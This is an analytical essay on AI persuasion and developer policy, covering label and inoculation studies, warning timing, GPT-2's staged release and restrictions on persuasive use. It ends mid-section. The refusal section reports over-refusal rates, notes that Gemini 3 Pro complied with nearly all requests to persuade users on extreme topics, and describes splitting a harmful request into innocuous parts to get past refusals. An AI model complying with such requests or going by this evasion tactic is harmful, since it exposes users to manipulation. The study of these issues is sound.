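In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues report an experiment from July 2024. They gave 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same text, but some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some nothing about the author.

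The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, yet their attitudes changed by almost the same amount as those of people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points, with a margin of error from −1.73 to 1.96. If the label had halved persuasion, the experiment would easily have detected it. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

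Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found the same in live conversation. One group saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout, and the chatbot shifted their attitudes by 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 for the group without a label. Nearly everyone remembered the label. But 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information.

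That explanation doesn't work for written messages. When Gallegos and colleagues named no author, only 31% of readers thought an AI had written the text, so the AI label did inform many people, but it didn't change how much the message persuaded them. More likely, readers judged the arguments by their content, and an AI author gave them no particular reason to doubt it. Knowing that a message is intended to persuade does give readers a reason to doubt its content.

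Some studies find that people react badly to AI authorship. Noels and colleagues cite research by Teigen and others in which labels made AI-written political arguments less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues found that older participants responded less to a message labelled as AI-written than to the same message labelled as human-written. They also list earlier studies in which people preferred human authors for news, health messages and charity appeals. But many of those studies measured how credible or good the text seemed, and people can rate a text lower without being less persuaded by it.

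Gallegos and colleagues used factual messages on issues about which few people have firm opinions. They expect that a label might matter more if AI wrote in a personal, human-sounding style. A label may therefore make AI messages less persuasive in some settings, but a developer shouldn't count on it to protect users from persuasion. Labels have other uses, such as letting people avoid AI text.

### Inoculation and how fast it fades

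Inoculation can reach large audiences. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* describes a field experiment on YouTube that showed 90-second videos in advertising slots to about 5.4 million users. The videos gave weakened examples of manipulation techniques such as emotional language, false choices between two options, and scapegoating. The paper also cites a 2010 review by Banas and Rains, which found that inoculation also helped people resist arguments the training hadn't covered.

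*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how long training protects people against misinformation. In five experiments with 11,759 people, training by text or video could remain effective for a month, while the effects of games seemed to fade faster. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the training helped restore the protection. According to the University of Oxford, the co-author Stephan Lewandowsky said that videos, games and text had nearly the same effects. A developer could therefore reasonably choose the cheapest format that people will finish and remember.

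These experiments were about misinformation, and the training may transfer poorly to chatbots. The YouTube videos taught people to spot emotional language, false choices and scapegoating. In the trials described earlier, AI persuaded people best when it made many factual claims, and listeners were poor at noticing which were inaccurate. Knowing how to spot scapegoating would not help them find the errors in a politely worded list of statistics.

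In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) designed training specifically about AI. Participants acted as a language model learning to predict words, follow instructions and earn higher ratings from people. They also wrote persuasive messages and saw examples of manipulation. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked with a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no stated cause, or recommended hotels.

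The training reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the control group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the trained group would have been. The study had only 274 participants, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. The researchers tested people in the same session as the training, so the study can't show whether it would have helped a month later.

### How early to warn

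The timing model described earlier assumed that protection lasts once people have gained it. This is reasonable for a bank's second-approval rule, which applies whether or not anyone remembers the announcement that prompted it, but much less reasonable for the wariness of individual users.

A simple formula illustrates the difference. Let R₀ be the reduction in persuasion just after a warning, t the number of months since then, and h the half-life, meaning the months it takes for half of the protection to fade. The reduction that remains is:

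R(t) = R₀ × 2^(−t/h)

The table starts from the 48% that Orchinik and Rand measured. The half-lives are assumptions, since nobody has measured how quickly the effect of a notice about persuasive chatbots fades.

| Months between warning and conversation | Reduction left if half fades in 1 month | Reduction left if half fades in 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 48% |
| 1 | 24% | 38% |
| 3 | 6% | 24% |
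| 6 | less than 1% | 12% |

If a warning's effect halves every month, a warning in June would do almost nothing for voters in November. A reminder in late October would do far more, even if it only repeated the June announcement. An announcement's initial effect would also be below 48%, because many people will never hear it.

A developer therefore has good reason to warn institutions and individuals on different schedules. Briefing banks and messaging platforms early still makes sense, because their new procedures don't fade. Individuals benefit most from a notice at the start of a conversation, with reminders before events such as elections. Monthly reminders would keep protection between 24% and 48% if half of it faded each month and every reminder worked as well as the first. That last assumption is optimistic if people start ignoring the reminders.

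The early announcement still matters for individuals in one way, by giving schools and journalists time to prepare the training and reminders that people will need later. But a developer shouldn't assume that a press release three months before launch has already protected the public.

Information can also help after the conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), researchers had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models raised belief as readily as they lowered it, but later corrections reversed the increase. A developer that discovers a problem after release therefore has good reason to contact affected users if it knows who they are and what the model told them.

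### When doubt spreads to true information

A warning can make people believe everything less, so that they resist honest advice along with manipulation. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2020), an experiment on social media headlines, found that a general warning about misleading articles reduced belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

Labels can have a similar effect. Gallegos and colleagues cite a study by Altay and Gilardi in which people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when they were true or written by humans. This is consistent with Gallegos and colleagues' own finding about persuasion. A label may make a reader doubt an isolated headline, but a full message also gives reasons that the reader can judge directly.

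Orchinik and Rand found that their chatbot warning lowered general trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, which wasn't statistically significant. They take this as a sign that the warning protects people against persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. But they always instructed their chatbots to persuade, so the experiments can't show whether a warned user would also reject good advice. Orchinik and Rand leave the warning's effects on beneficial persuasion to future work.

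The clearer result from Fan and colleagues is that the training made people harder to persuade in general. Fewer trained participants gave money to the chatbot without a cause, but fewer also gave to a good cause, Save the Children. Among those who did give, trained participants gave more than the control group to the charity (about $72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). The researchers read this as a sign that people were telling the two requests apart. That may be right, but these averages come from small groups of people who had already agreed to give.

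Warnings can also help people deny the truth, an effect known as the liar's dividend. When a politician dismisses genuine leaked messages as AI-generated, a company's warning about its model makes the denial sound more credible.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested this in *The Liar's Dividend*, with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about real political scandals, and some also read a made-up response in which the politician called the story misinformation. These denials raised support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but were largely ineffective against video. The finding is relevant here because chatbots persuade best through text. Denials may also work better against video now that AI can produce realistic footage.

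The experiments tested politicians' denials, not developers' warnings, so they can't show how much a warning adds to the problem. Many people already know that AI can write convincing text. The wording of a warning probably matters, though. Liars can use a statement that "nobody can tell what is real any more" as an excuse, but a statement that a particular chatbot has instructions to argue for one side is much less useful to them because it doesn't cast doubt on evidence from other sources.

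### Trust can fall while judgement improves

A fall in trust isn't necessarily harmful. Calibrated trust means relying on a source when it is right and not when it is wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose that users follow an AI's advice 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, and that after a warning these rates fall to 65% and 30%.

| | Before the warning | After the warning | Change |
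|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI when it is right | 80% | 65% | −15 points |
| Follow the AI when it is wrong | 60% | 30% | −30 points |
| Difference (discrimination) | 20 points | 35 points | +15 points |

People rely on the AI less, both when it is right and when it is wrong, so a survey of trust would show a decline. But they have become better at telling when to follow its advice. Discrimination, the gap between how often they follow right and wrong advice, has grown from 20 points to 35.

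Whether better discrimination leaves people better off depends on how often the AI is right, as the next table shows for 100 pieces of advice.

| Share of advice that is right | Right advice no longer followed | Wrong advice no longer followed | How costly a mistake must be for the warning to pay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 15 | 0.5 times the value of good advice |
| 70% | 10.5 | 9 | 1.2 times |
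| 90% | 13.5 | 3 | 4.5 times |

With an AI that is right 70% of the time, close to the accuracy of the most persuasive systems in the 2025 experiments, the warning leads people to reject slightly more good advice than bad. It still helps overall if following bad advice does at least 1.2 times as much harm as following good advice does good. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the harm has to be at least 4.5 times the benefit. Sending your savings to a scammer easily meets that condition, but following a mediocre recipe doesn't.

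This is an argument against attaching the same warning to every answer an assistant gives. A warning helps most where the model has instructions to persuade or where the user could lose a lot. If it appeared only in those conversations, people would also see it less often and might take longer to start ignoring it.

None of the chatbot warning trials measured all four percentages in the example. To measure them, researchers would have to give people both good and bad advice, with and without a warning. Asking people how much they trust AI instead can be badly misleading. In the conspiracy experiments, participants reported more trust in AI after it argued for a conspiracy theory than after it argued against one.

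## Arguments for and against signalling before deployment

Signalling before deployment means telling the public, governments or other developers about a capability before releasing the system that has it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could extend an opening sentence into several fairly coherent paragraphs. GPT-2 is the best-documented case of a warning followed by staged access, and people who worked on the release still disagree about whether OpenAI was too cautious.

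### GPT-2, from warning to full release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* that people might use its full 1.5-billion-parameter model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam, phishing and abuse, so it decided not to release the model. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model, but thought that withholding it would limit their number at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

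The February announcement gave no date for the full model and no plan for stages. OpenAI added the plan in May.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the released version | Share of full size | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Warned of misuse and withheld the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Announced staged release and began sharing the two larger versions with partners |
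| August | 774 million | 50% | Reported its partners' early results |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Released the full model and a tool for detecting its text |

In August, OpenAI reported a test by two Cornell University researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain. In one group of readers, 72% judged articles written with GPT-2 to be credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects a human working with the model. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

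By November, Cornell researchers had also asked people to rate the credibility of each version's text out of 10. According to OpenAI, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The full model scored only 0.19 points higher than the 774-million version, compared with a gain of 0.65 between the two smaller versions, and this made OpenAI more inclined to release it.

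The two tests support different conclusions because they use different comparisons. In August, readers compared GPT-2 with professional journalists, and its scores came close to theirs. In November, OpenAI compared the full model with a version that was already public and found little difference. If developers rely only on the November kind of comparison, small increases can add up unnoticed. Neither test measured whether anyone changed their mind, so the scores can't be used to estimate persuasive effects.

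OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged this too low for the detector to be used alone. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts were AI-written, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, it would flag 950 AI posts and 4,950 human posts, so more than four in five flagged posts would be human-written. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Nine months of staged release therefore showed that a reliable defence was missing, but didn't produce one.

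By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington cooperated by adopting similar staged releases. Although models larger than GPT-2 became public between August and November, OpenAI finished its original plan to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

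A replication nearly cut short OpenAI's plan for releasing GPT-2. *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*, from Georgetown University's policy centre CSET, describes how the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he had copied the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. In an *Addendum* to his account, Leahy admitted that his copy was far weaker than the original. On a test of predicting words in long passages, its error score was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2, even though he had used at least as much hardware. A developer that hears of a rival's replication should therefore ask for measurements before concluding that its lead is over.

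OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, but it did see people discussing how the model might help with spam and phishing. It believed that media attention had prompted this discussion. If so, the warning spread the idea of misuse to people who might not otherwise have considered it.

### The charge of hype and the limits of the case

Many language researchers disliked the announcement from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised their complaints within a day. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to get media coverage. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) explained the suspected motive, which was that reporters would write more about a model that seemed dangerous, and the coverage would make OpenAI better known and its safety research look more valuable.

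OpenAI gave critics a good reason for suspicion by letting a few journalists try the full model when researchers couldn't. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator?* quotes Matt Gardner, a language researcher who concluded from this that OpenAI had hyped the story on purpose. The digital rights group EFF agreed that cheap, convincing AI text deserved a public debate, but complained that OpenAI had listed general risks without a rigorous assessment. Outsiders couldn't study those risks or look for ways to reduce them.

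People who worked on AI policy reacted more warmly. According to CSET, many of them didn't consider GPT-2 especially risky but welcomed an attempt to develop publication rules before riskier models arrived. Jack Clark of OpenAI similarly defended the announcement as a way to start a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should do it. OpenAI may well have wanted both the attention and the debate. It invited journalists, so it did seek coverage, but that doesn't make its concern insincere.

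The dispute returned in 2025, when OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" and connected that caution to an earlier belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, denied that this belief had played any part. Brundage argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step and shared what it learned, the same approach it now recommended as "iterative deployment".

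Brundage is right about the months from May onwards, but in February OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the full model. His other objection matters more for future warnings. He feared that OpenAI was setting a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Almost no warning about persuasion could meet that standard, because the harm is hard to see even after it happens.

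The outcome in 2019 doesn't show who was right, because there was no comparable release without a warning. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the warning helped, that the model was too weak to be worth misusing, or that misuse went unnoticed. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

GPT-2 was also a weak persuader by today's standards. On familiar topics, it produced a reasonable sample about half the time, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. It continued a text instead of answering a particular person's doubts over several turns. Hackenburg and colleagues tested chatbots that beat champion debaters at this task. The uneventful end to GPT-2's release is therefore very weak evidence of what would follow the release of a much stronger persuader. It is better evidence of how researchers, rivals and the press respond to a warning.

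### What early notice gives people

GPT-2's research partners had access to the largest version for months before its public release. They used the time to study credibility, extremist propaganda, bias and detection. The group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, for instance, found that extremists could adapt the model by training it further on their own material. The group did this itself for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating. OpenAI was judging its own project, but the partners did produce studies that required early access.

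EFF doubted that the extra time would protect the public, since no software maker could patch people's exposure to convincing fake text. It argued that waiting would only increase the risk as powerful institutions reproduced the work. This is a strong objection to silence but a weaker one to early warning, because EFF also wanted society to learn about the problem and prepare.

Advance notice is more useful when it is specific. An election authority that hears in July about a persuasive model due in October could set up a phone line where voters can check suspicious messages about polling, and agree with platforms on how to report fake campaigns. It could do little with a general announcement that AI is becoming more persuasive. Eric Zelikman, who defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, thought that withholding GPT-2 gave lawmakers an opportunity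 to respond. But he wrote that he would have preferred a fixed delay if he had believed any length was enough for the law to catch up.

Another argument for warning early is that people should have a chance to object to a technology that others will use on them. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* states that everyone affected by AI should have a "significant say" in how it develops. An objection is most useful while the developer can still change its plans. In August 2019, OpenAI said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could alter its decision about the full model, so critics at least knew what might change that decision.

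But telling people about a persuasive model does not secure their consent, since a voter who objects cannot veto it and may receive its messages anyway. OpenAI also argues that people contribute more to the debate once they have used a system. That is plausible for a coding assistant, whose users soon discover its mistakes, but much less convincing for a persuasive chatbot. Users tend not to notice inaccurate claims, and a month of conversations could change the opinions that the developer wants to hear.

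Learning from each release also works badly if the next model is very different. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment suits frequent releases with minor changes between them, and that some future systems may differ significantly from earlier ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme AI risks, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Early notice lets people raise that objection before release, but doesn't remove it.

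A warning can also allow outsiders to check the developer's claims. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang tried to assess GPT-2 from its published samples. OpenAI's best-known sample was a story about English-speaking unicorns, which had one distinctive horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang suspected that the absurd subject hid the model's incoherence. He then had to publish a correction because he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. The right ones were much closer in quality to the stories OpenAI had chosen.

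Outsiders who see only samples can underestimate a model as well as overestimate it. Zhang wanted OpenAI to publish everything so that others could verify its claims. Testing claims about persuasion requires less openness. An independent team can run a randomised trial on a chatbot that stays on the developer's servers, as long as the team gets the version customers will use and may publish whatever it finds. Without this access, outsiders can't test what a developer announces.

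Finally, a public statement makes it more embarrassing for a developer to break its word. OpenAI promised in February 2019 to discuss its strategy again in six months, and did so in August. But embarrassment cannot force a developer to keep a commitment. OpenAI publicly listed persuasion among its tracked risks in 2023 and dropped the category in 2025, although critics could see what had changed.

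A promise can also commit a developer to a restriction that is no longer useful. Larger models had appeared by the time OpenAI completed its GPT-2 plan, so the remaining restriction could protect hardly anyone. OpenAI lost little by keeping to the plan because it wasn't selling GPT-2. A company with paying customers would do better to announce in advance what would end a restriction early, such as a rival releasing an equally persuasive model, so that it can lift the restriction without seeming to break its promise.

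### The costs of raising an alarm

A warning reveals to abusers that a capability exists and to rivals that it is achievable. The talk of spam and phishing after GPT-2's launch is some evidence for the first concern, and Leahy's defiance suggests that withholding a model can make people want to copy it. But the groups that replicated GPT-2 already had the skills and computers they needed, and several might have built something similar without the announcement. Zelikman made the related point that governments and large corporations stood to gain most from automated propaganda and could easily pay for their own model.

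Less capable abusers do learn from headlines, but they need access to a model to misuse it. The objection that warnings tip off abusers is therefore strongest when a warning coincides with open access or explains how to make a model more persuasive. Large published trials had already shown by 2026 that chatbots can change minds, so repeating this would help an abuser very little, while describing a new training method could help them a lot.

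When a company warns that its model is dangerously persuasive, suspicion of marketing is harder to avoid than with most other dangerous capabilities, because advertisers and campaigns want to buy persuasion. Even statements about safety raise this suspicion. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, told Nolan that OpenAI's 2025 account of its safety approach felt like "marketing".

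A warning can be true even if it benefits the company that issues it. Audiences can judge it by what the company gives up. If a company calls its model dangerous and then turns away campaign customers for six months, it loses money that a company seeking only publicity would have earned. A warning accompanied by an immediate sales drive is less credible, although its measurements may still be sound.

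Under the heading "Legislation Needs Hype", Zelikman argued that attention was valuable in itself. He thought an outright refusal to release GPT-2 had more force than a promise to wait for better laws, which would sound like a threat. The press coverage is a reason not to rely on attention, however. According to The Next Web, the story immediately became about OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, and few outlets reported the research itself. EFF cites the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse", which would not have helped readers decide how to treat a suspicious email.

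People may stop believing warnings if several are followed by no visible harm. This is more likely with warnings about persuasion, because good preparation prevents some of the harm and much of the rest goes unnoticed when covert operations succeed. As a result, even an honest developer can seem to be exaggerating.

A simple calculation illustrates this. Suppose the public starts out thinking it equally likely that a developer is careful or that it exaggerates. Visible harm follows 20% of a careful developer's warnings and 5% of an exaggerating developer's. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, gives the probability that the developer is careful after three warnings without visible harm:

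P(careful) = (0.5 × 0.8³) / (0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.95³) ≈ 0.37

The developer's credibility has fallen from 50% to 37%, even if all three warnings were justified. Suppose each warning also included a measurement that outsiders tried to repeat, and that they confirm 90% of a careful developer's results and 30% of an exaggerating developer's. If they confirm all three, the developer's credibility rises to about 94% even without visible harm, assuming that confirmation and harm are independent. The input percentages are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. A developer protects its credibility better by warning about an ability that others can measure now than by predicting a disaster that may never become visible.

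The remaining objection is that warnings also make people suspicious of honest messages. In 2019, OpenAI advised the public to become more sceptical of text online, which includes doctors' emails as well as scams. Zhang was optimistic about this scepticism and compared AI text to Photoshop, which caused fears of mass deception when it was new but did little damage because people learned that photos could be fake. He concluded that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once the public knows about them.

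Zelikman replied that people mostly use photos to support what they say in words, and that they can't do without words. If readers distrusted all text from strangers, people might have to prove their identity before posting or listen only to those they already trusted, which would narrow online debate. He also worried about astroturfing, in which someone invents thousands of supporters to make a position look popular. Knowing that this is possible doesn't help a reader tell which of 500 comments are real.

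Photoshop is also a poor guide to persuasive chatbots because a faked photo stops being persuasive once the viewer knows it is fake, while a chatbot's argument may still persuade someone who knows that an AI wrote it, as happened in the experiments with labels. Notices about a chatbot's purpose worked better, which favours a warning about a particular system over advice to distrust everything.

### Whom to tell, and how much

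Several of these objections apply to announcements to everyone at once, and a developer can avoid some of them by choosing its audience.

| Audience | What it can do with the notice | Objections that this choice avoids | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and election bodies | Request tests; prepare officials and public advice | Publicity, tips for abusers, general suspicion | The public has no say; officials could want the system for themselves |
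| Platforms and banks | Look for mass messaging; change payment checks | Publicity and general suspicion | Small firms may be left out; staff may leak |
| Outside researchers | Repeat the measurements; study countermeasures | Claims that nobody can check | The developer may choose friendly testers or restrict what they publish |
| The public | Object, prepare and demand rules | Secrecy and a lack of consent | Hype, lost credibility and suspicion of honest messages |

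Developers need to take particular care when briefing governments about persuasive capabilities, because the party in power also runs election campaigns. Ministers briefed privately could learn which methods work before their opponents do. A developer could reduce that advantage by briefing an independent election authority instead, or by telling all major parties on the same day.

The UK's AI Security Institute writes in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has tested more than 30 models since 2023 and at first shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. It later published a report because it believed the public needed accessible evidence about AI's progress. A related government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, credits the institute with helping developers fix vulnerabilities before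 their systems are widely used. Private notice works well for that purpose but is less suited to a general ability to persuade, which developers can't simply fix.

Notifying other developers privately can be difficult. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that talking with groups that had replicated GPT-2 required candor about proprietary systems, and that it was often unclear whom to contact or what procedure to follow. Competing companies would need to settle those questions before a persuasive model is ready, since a four-week release schedule leaves little time to find the right person.

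The other choice is how much to reveal.

| Content | Who benefits most | Objections that this choice avoids | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | People who have never heard of the danger | Gives abusers and rivals little help | Nobody can check it, so it invites the charge of hype |
| How strong it is | Institutions deciding how much to prepare | Vague alarm; claims that nobody can test | A high score may attract campaigns and challenge rivals |
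| How the developer obtained it | Researchers who want to repeat or counter it | Doubts about whether the result is real | Abusers can copy the method |

It is usually best to tell the public how strong a persuasive model's effect is, but to give the method only to researchers the developer has vetted. A bank or an election authority that knows a model moves attitudes by 14 points can judge the danger without learning how to reproduce the effect. An abuser would want the training data, the reward model and the transcripts of successful conversations, but few members of the public have any use for them.

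This choice still prevents independent researchers outside the chosen group from repeating the work exactly, and a company might call a method dangerous just to protect a trade secret. OpenAI addressed part of this problem in 2019 by publishing the legal agreement it used to share GPT-2, so that others could see and reuse the terms. A developer could also publish the survey questions, the neutral comparison chat and the raw ratings, which are enough for outsiders to design a similar trial.

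### What makes a warning credible

OpenAI's first warning about GPT-2 gave its audience little to help them decide whether to believe it. OpenAI published language benchmarks but no measurements of misuse, and outside researchers couldn't test the full model. It promised another discussion in six months but didn't say when it might release the model. It advised readers to be more sceptical but didn't suggest any specific action. OpenAI had much better evidence by November, including numbers from Cornell and a demonstration of misuse from Middlebury, but that was nine months after the warning.

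The lack of a release date bothered even people who accepted that some delay might be reasonable. Zhang suggested that OpenAI could hold back the code briefly, if it thought the risk justified doing so, and commit to publishing by a specific date. But a fixed date would create a problem if tests then revealed a serious fault. OpenAI reached a sensible compromise in its August statement, where it said it planned to release the full model in a few months and named the findings that could change this plan. The model came out in November. The developer of a persuasive system could similarly promise not to open access before a certain date and list the results that would push the date back.

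A credible warning about persuasion might state that, in a trial with 1,000 people per group, the new model moved attitudes 14 points more than a neutral chat did, and that an outside team measured 13 points. It would also give the earliest date on which other companies could build the model into their products, and advise anyone whom an online acquaintance asks for money to phone a relative before paying. A journalist could check the trial result with the outside team, and later check whether other companies got access before the stated date. The advice would still be good if the developer had overstated the model's ability.

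The British government's announcement of AISI's report also states the report's limits. It describes the report as an account of what AI systems can do in controlled tests, not a prediction or an assessment of real-world risks. A developer that presents its persuasion results this way makes no forecast, so critics couldn't fairly call the results a false alarm if no election scandal followed.

### Public statements about persuasion in 2025 and 2026

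Researchers and a government institute have made some of the most specific public statements about AI persuasion. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* presented the 2025 experiments on political persuasion to a general audience on the day *Science* published them. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues said that their comparison of AI with expert humans had "significant implications for political communication". These statements come with large randomised trials, and the institute doesn't sell chatbots, so the charge that they are marketing is weak.

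However, several of the tested models were already in public use, so the statements could serve as early notice only of later, stronger models. The same was true of Google DeepMind's manipulation study, although its published materials make Google's claims easier to test than OpenAI's were in February 2019.

OpenAI's public position on persuasion has been less specific. It dropped the persuasion category on the grounds that many of the risks need society-wide solutions. That is also a reason to tell society more, and earlier, but the 2025 framework didn't commit OpenAI to doing so. In a September 2026 post, OpenAI called for "extreme caution" and said it was concerned that no one is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. This is a serious warning about AI in general, but an election official couldn't use it to decide how to prepare for persuasive chatbots.

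Developers could get evidence like the researchers' before release by giving an outside team access to the finished model and agreeing in advance that the team may publish whatever it finds. Recruitment for such a trial takes only about a week, so the team could report before the first customers get access.

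## Restrictions on persuasive use and when to lift them

A developer that knows its model is highly persuasive can ban some uses, train the model to refuse them, slow its replies, check who its customers are, watch for coordinated campaigns, require disclosure, or limit what the model knows about people. Each restriction stops some misuse but also hinders people with good reasons to use the model. Most work only while the developer runs the model itself, so it has to put them in place before other companies build on the model.

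### Bans on campaigning and impersonation

OpenAI prohibits political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and attempts to discourage people from voting, along with fraud, spam and impersonation. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The definition includes implied advocacy, and OpenAI can restrict the accounts of people who break the rule. A party that wanted 50,000 letters to newspapers would break it, but a voter who wanted help with one letter presumably wouldn't. A pressure group arguing about a policy that isn't on any ballot falls outside this definition, so OpenAI would have to treat its work as lobbying.

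Anthropic loosened its ban on all political lobbying and campaigning after users complained that it also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. It now prohibits uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. In its 2026 election tests, Anthropic lists creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that its model Claude should fulfil. The same batch of leaflets might therefore break OpenAI's rules but comply with Anthropic's.

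Anthropic's approach burdens legitimate users less, but it leaves a large risk unaddressed. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI persuaded people best by giving them many facts, so a campaign could have a large effect without lying or targeting particular voters. OpenAI's focus on scale addresses that risk better, and a company can apply it to every party without judging whose arguments are honest.

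Bans depend on someone noticing the banned use. In January 2024, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, OpenAI cut off the start-up Delphi over Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Delphi had made it for a super PAC, an American political group that can spend unlimited sums in support of a candidate. OpenAI had enforced its rule, but the super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model.

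A ban on impersonation is also hard to enforce, because the developer often can't tell whether a user who asks for a message "in my voice" is who they claim to be. A strict ban would block satire and stop a history teacher from having pupils question an AI playing Napoleon.

### Trained refusal

A model that refuses a request prevents misuse without anyone having to investigate it. OpenAI added a refusal for political persuasion tasks when it introduced its deep research tool. The refusal was narrow, since the model didn't refuse any of the company's three persuasion tests. OpenAI reported that in the ChangeMyView test, a reply from the model had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human reply.

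Companies differ greatly in how well they train models to refuse. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, told recent models to persuade users on harmful topics such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted it less than 10% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, although the researchers didn't try to bypass its safety training. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted it only 35% of the time, so a developer can't assume that a new version will refuse the requests that the previous one refused.

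Those are topics on which nearly everyone wants a refusal. Politics is harder, because a model that declines to write for one side of a tax debate more often than for the other is taking sides. A developer should therefore test matched requests from both sides, as well as requests that it wants the model to accept. For the second kind of test, Anthropic pairs 300 harmful election requests with 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%.

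A model that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test could still comply with as many as 1% of such requests, at the usual 95% confidence level. Someone who sent 10,000 similar requests by script might then get 100 replies. A user can also split a harmful request into parts that a student might reasonably ask for, such as the best arguments for rent control, then a simpler version, then an answer to a sceptical landlord.

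Refusal training also makes models refuse harmless requests. In OpenAI's tests of such requests on safety-related subjects, deep research refused about 14% and GPT-4o about 29%. The tests weren't specifically about politics, but a vaccination chatbot that refused one in seven harmless questions from parents would be of little use to a health service.

### Slower and shorter replies

When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the message length and typing speed of coached debaters, its persuasive advantage over them disappeared. A developer could set the same limits for its product, and they would be easy to enforce in its own app because it controls how fast text appears there.

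The rule would slow responses for everyone else. At the debaters' pace of 54 words every 95 seconds, a 600-word explanation of a tax form would take more than 17 minutes.

The limit would also do little about scale. An organisation running 1,000 conversations at once, each lasting 14 minutes as in the trials, could still hold about 4,300 an hour. The limit would cut the effect of each conversation from about 13.8 points to the coached debaters' 9.7, but the organisation could make up the difference by talking to 42% more people. It would hardly affect text-message campaigns, because their messages are short anyway and recipients may take hours to answer.

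A cap on how many people a customer can contact targets campaigns more directly. A limit of 200 new recipients a day would let a customer reach at most 6,000 people in 30 days. A hospital that wanted to remind 100,000 patients about appointments would need an exemption. The developer would also need a way to count recipients, because it can see API requests and replies but not where the customer sends those replies.

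Speed limits may still suit a few situations. A developer could limit speed only when a customer's instructions tell the model to persuade, so someone getting help with a tax form wouldn't be slowed down. But customers would then have a reason to disguise those instructions, so the developer would also have to check conversations.

### Verified accounts and monitoring

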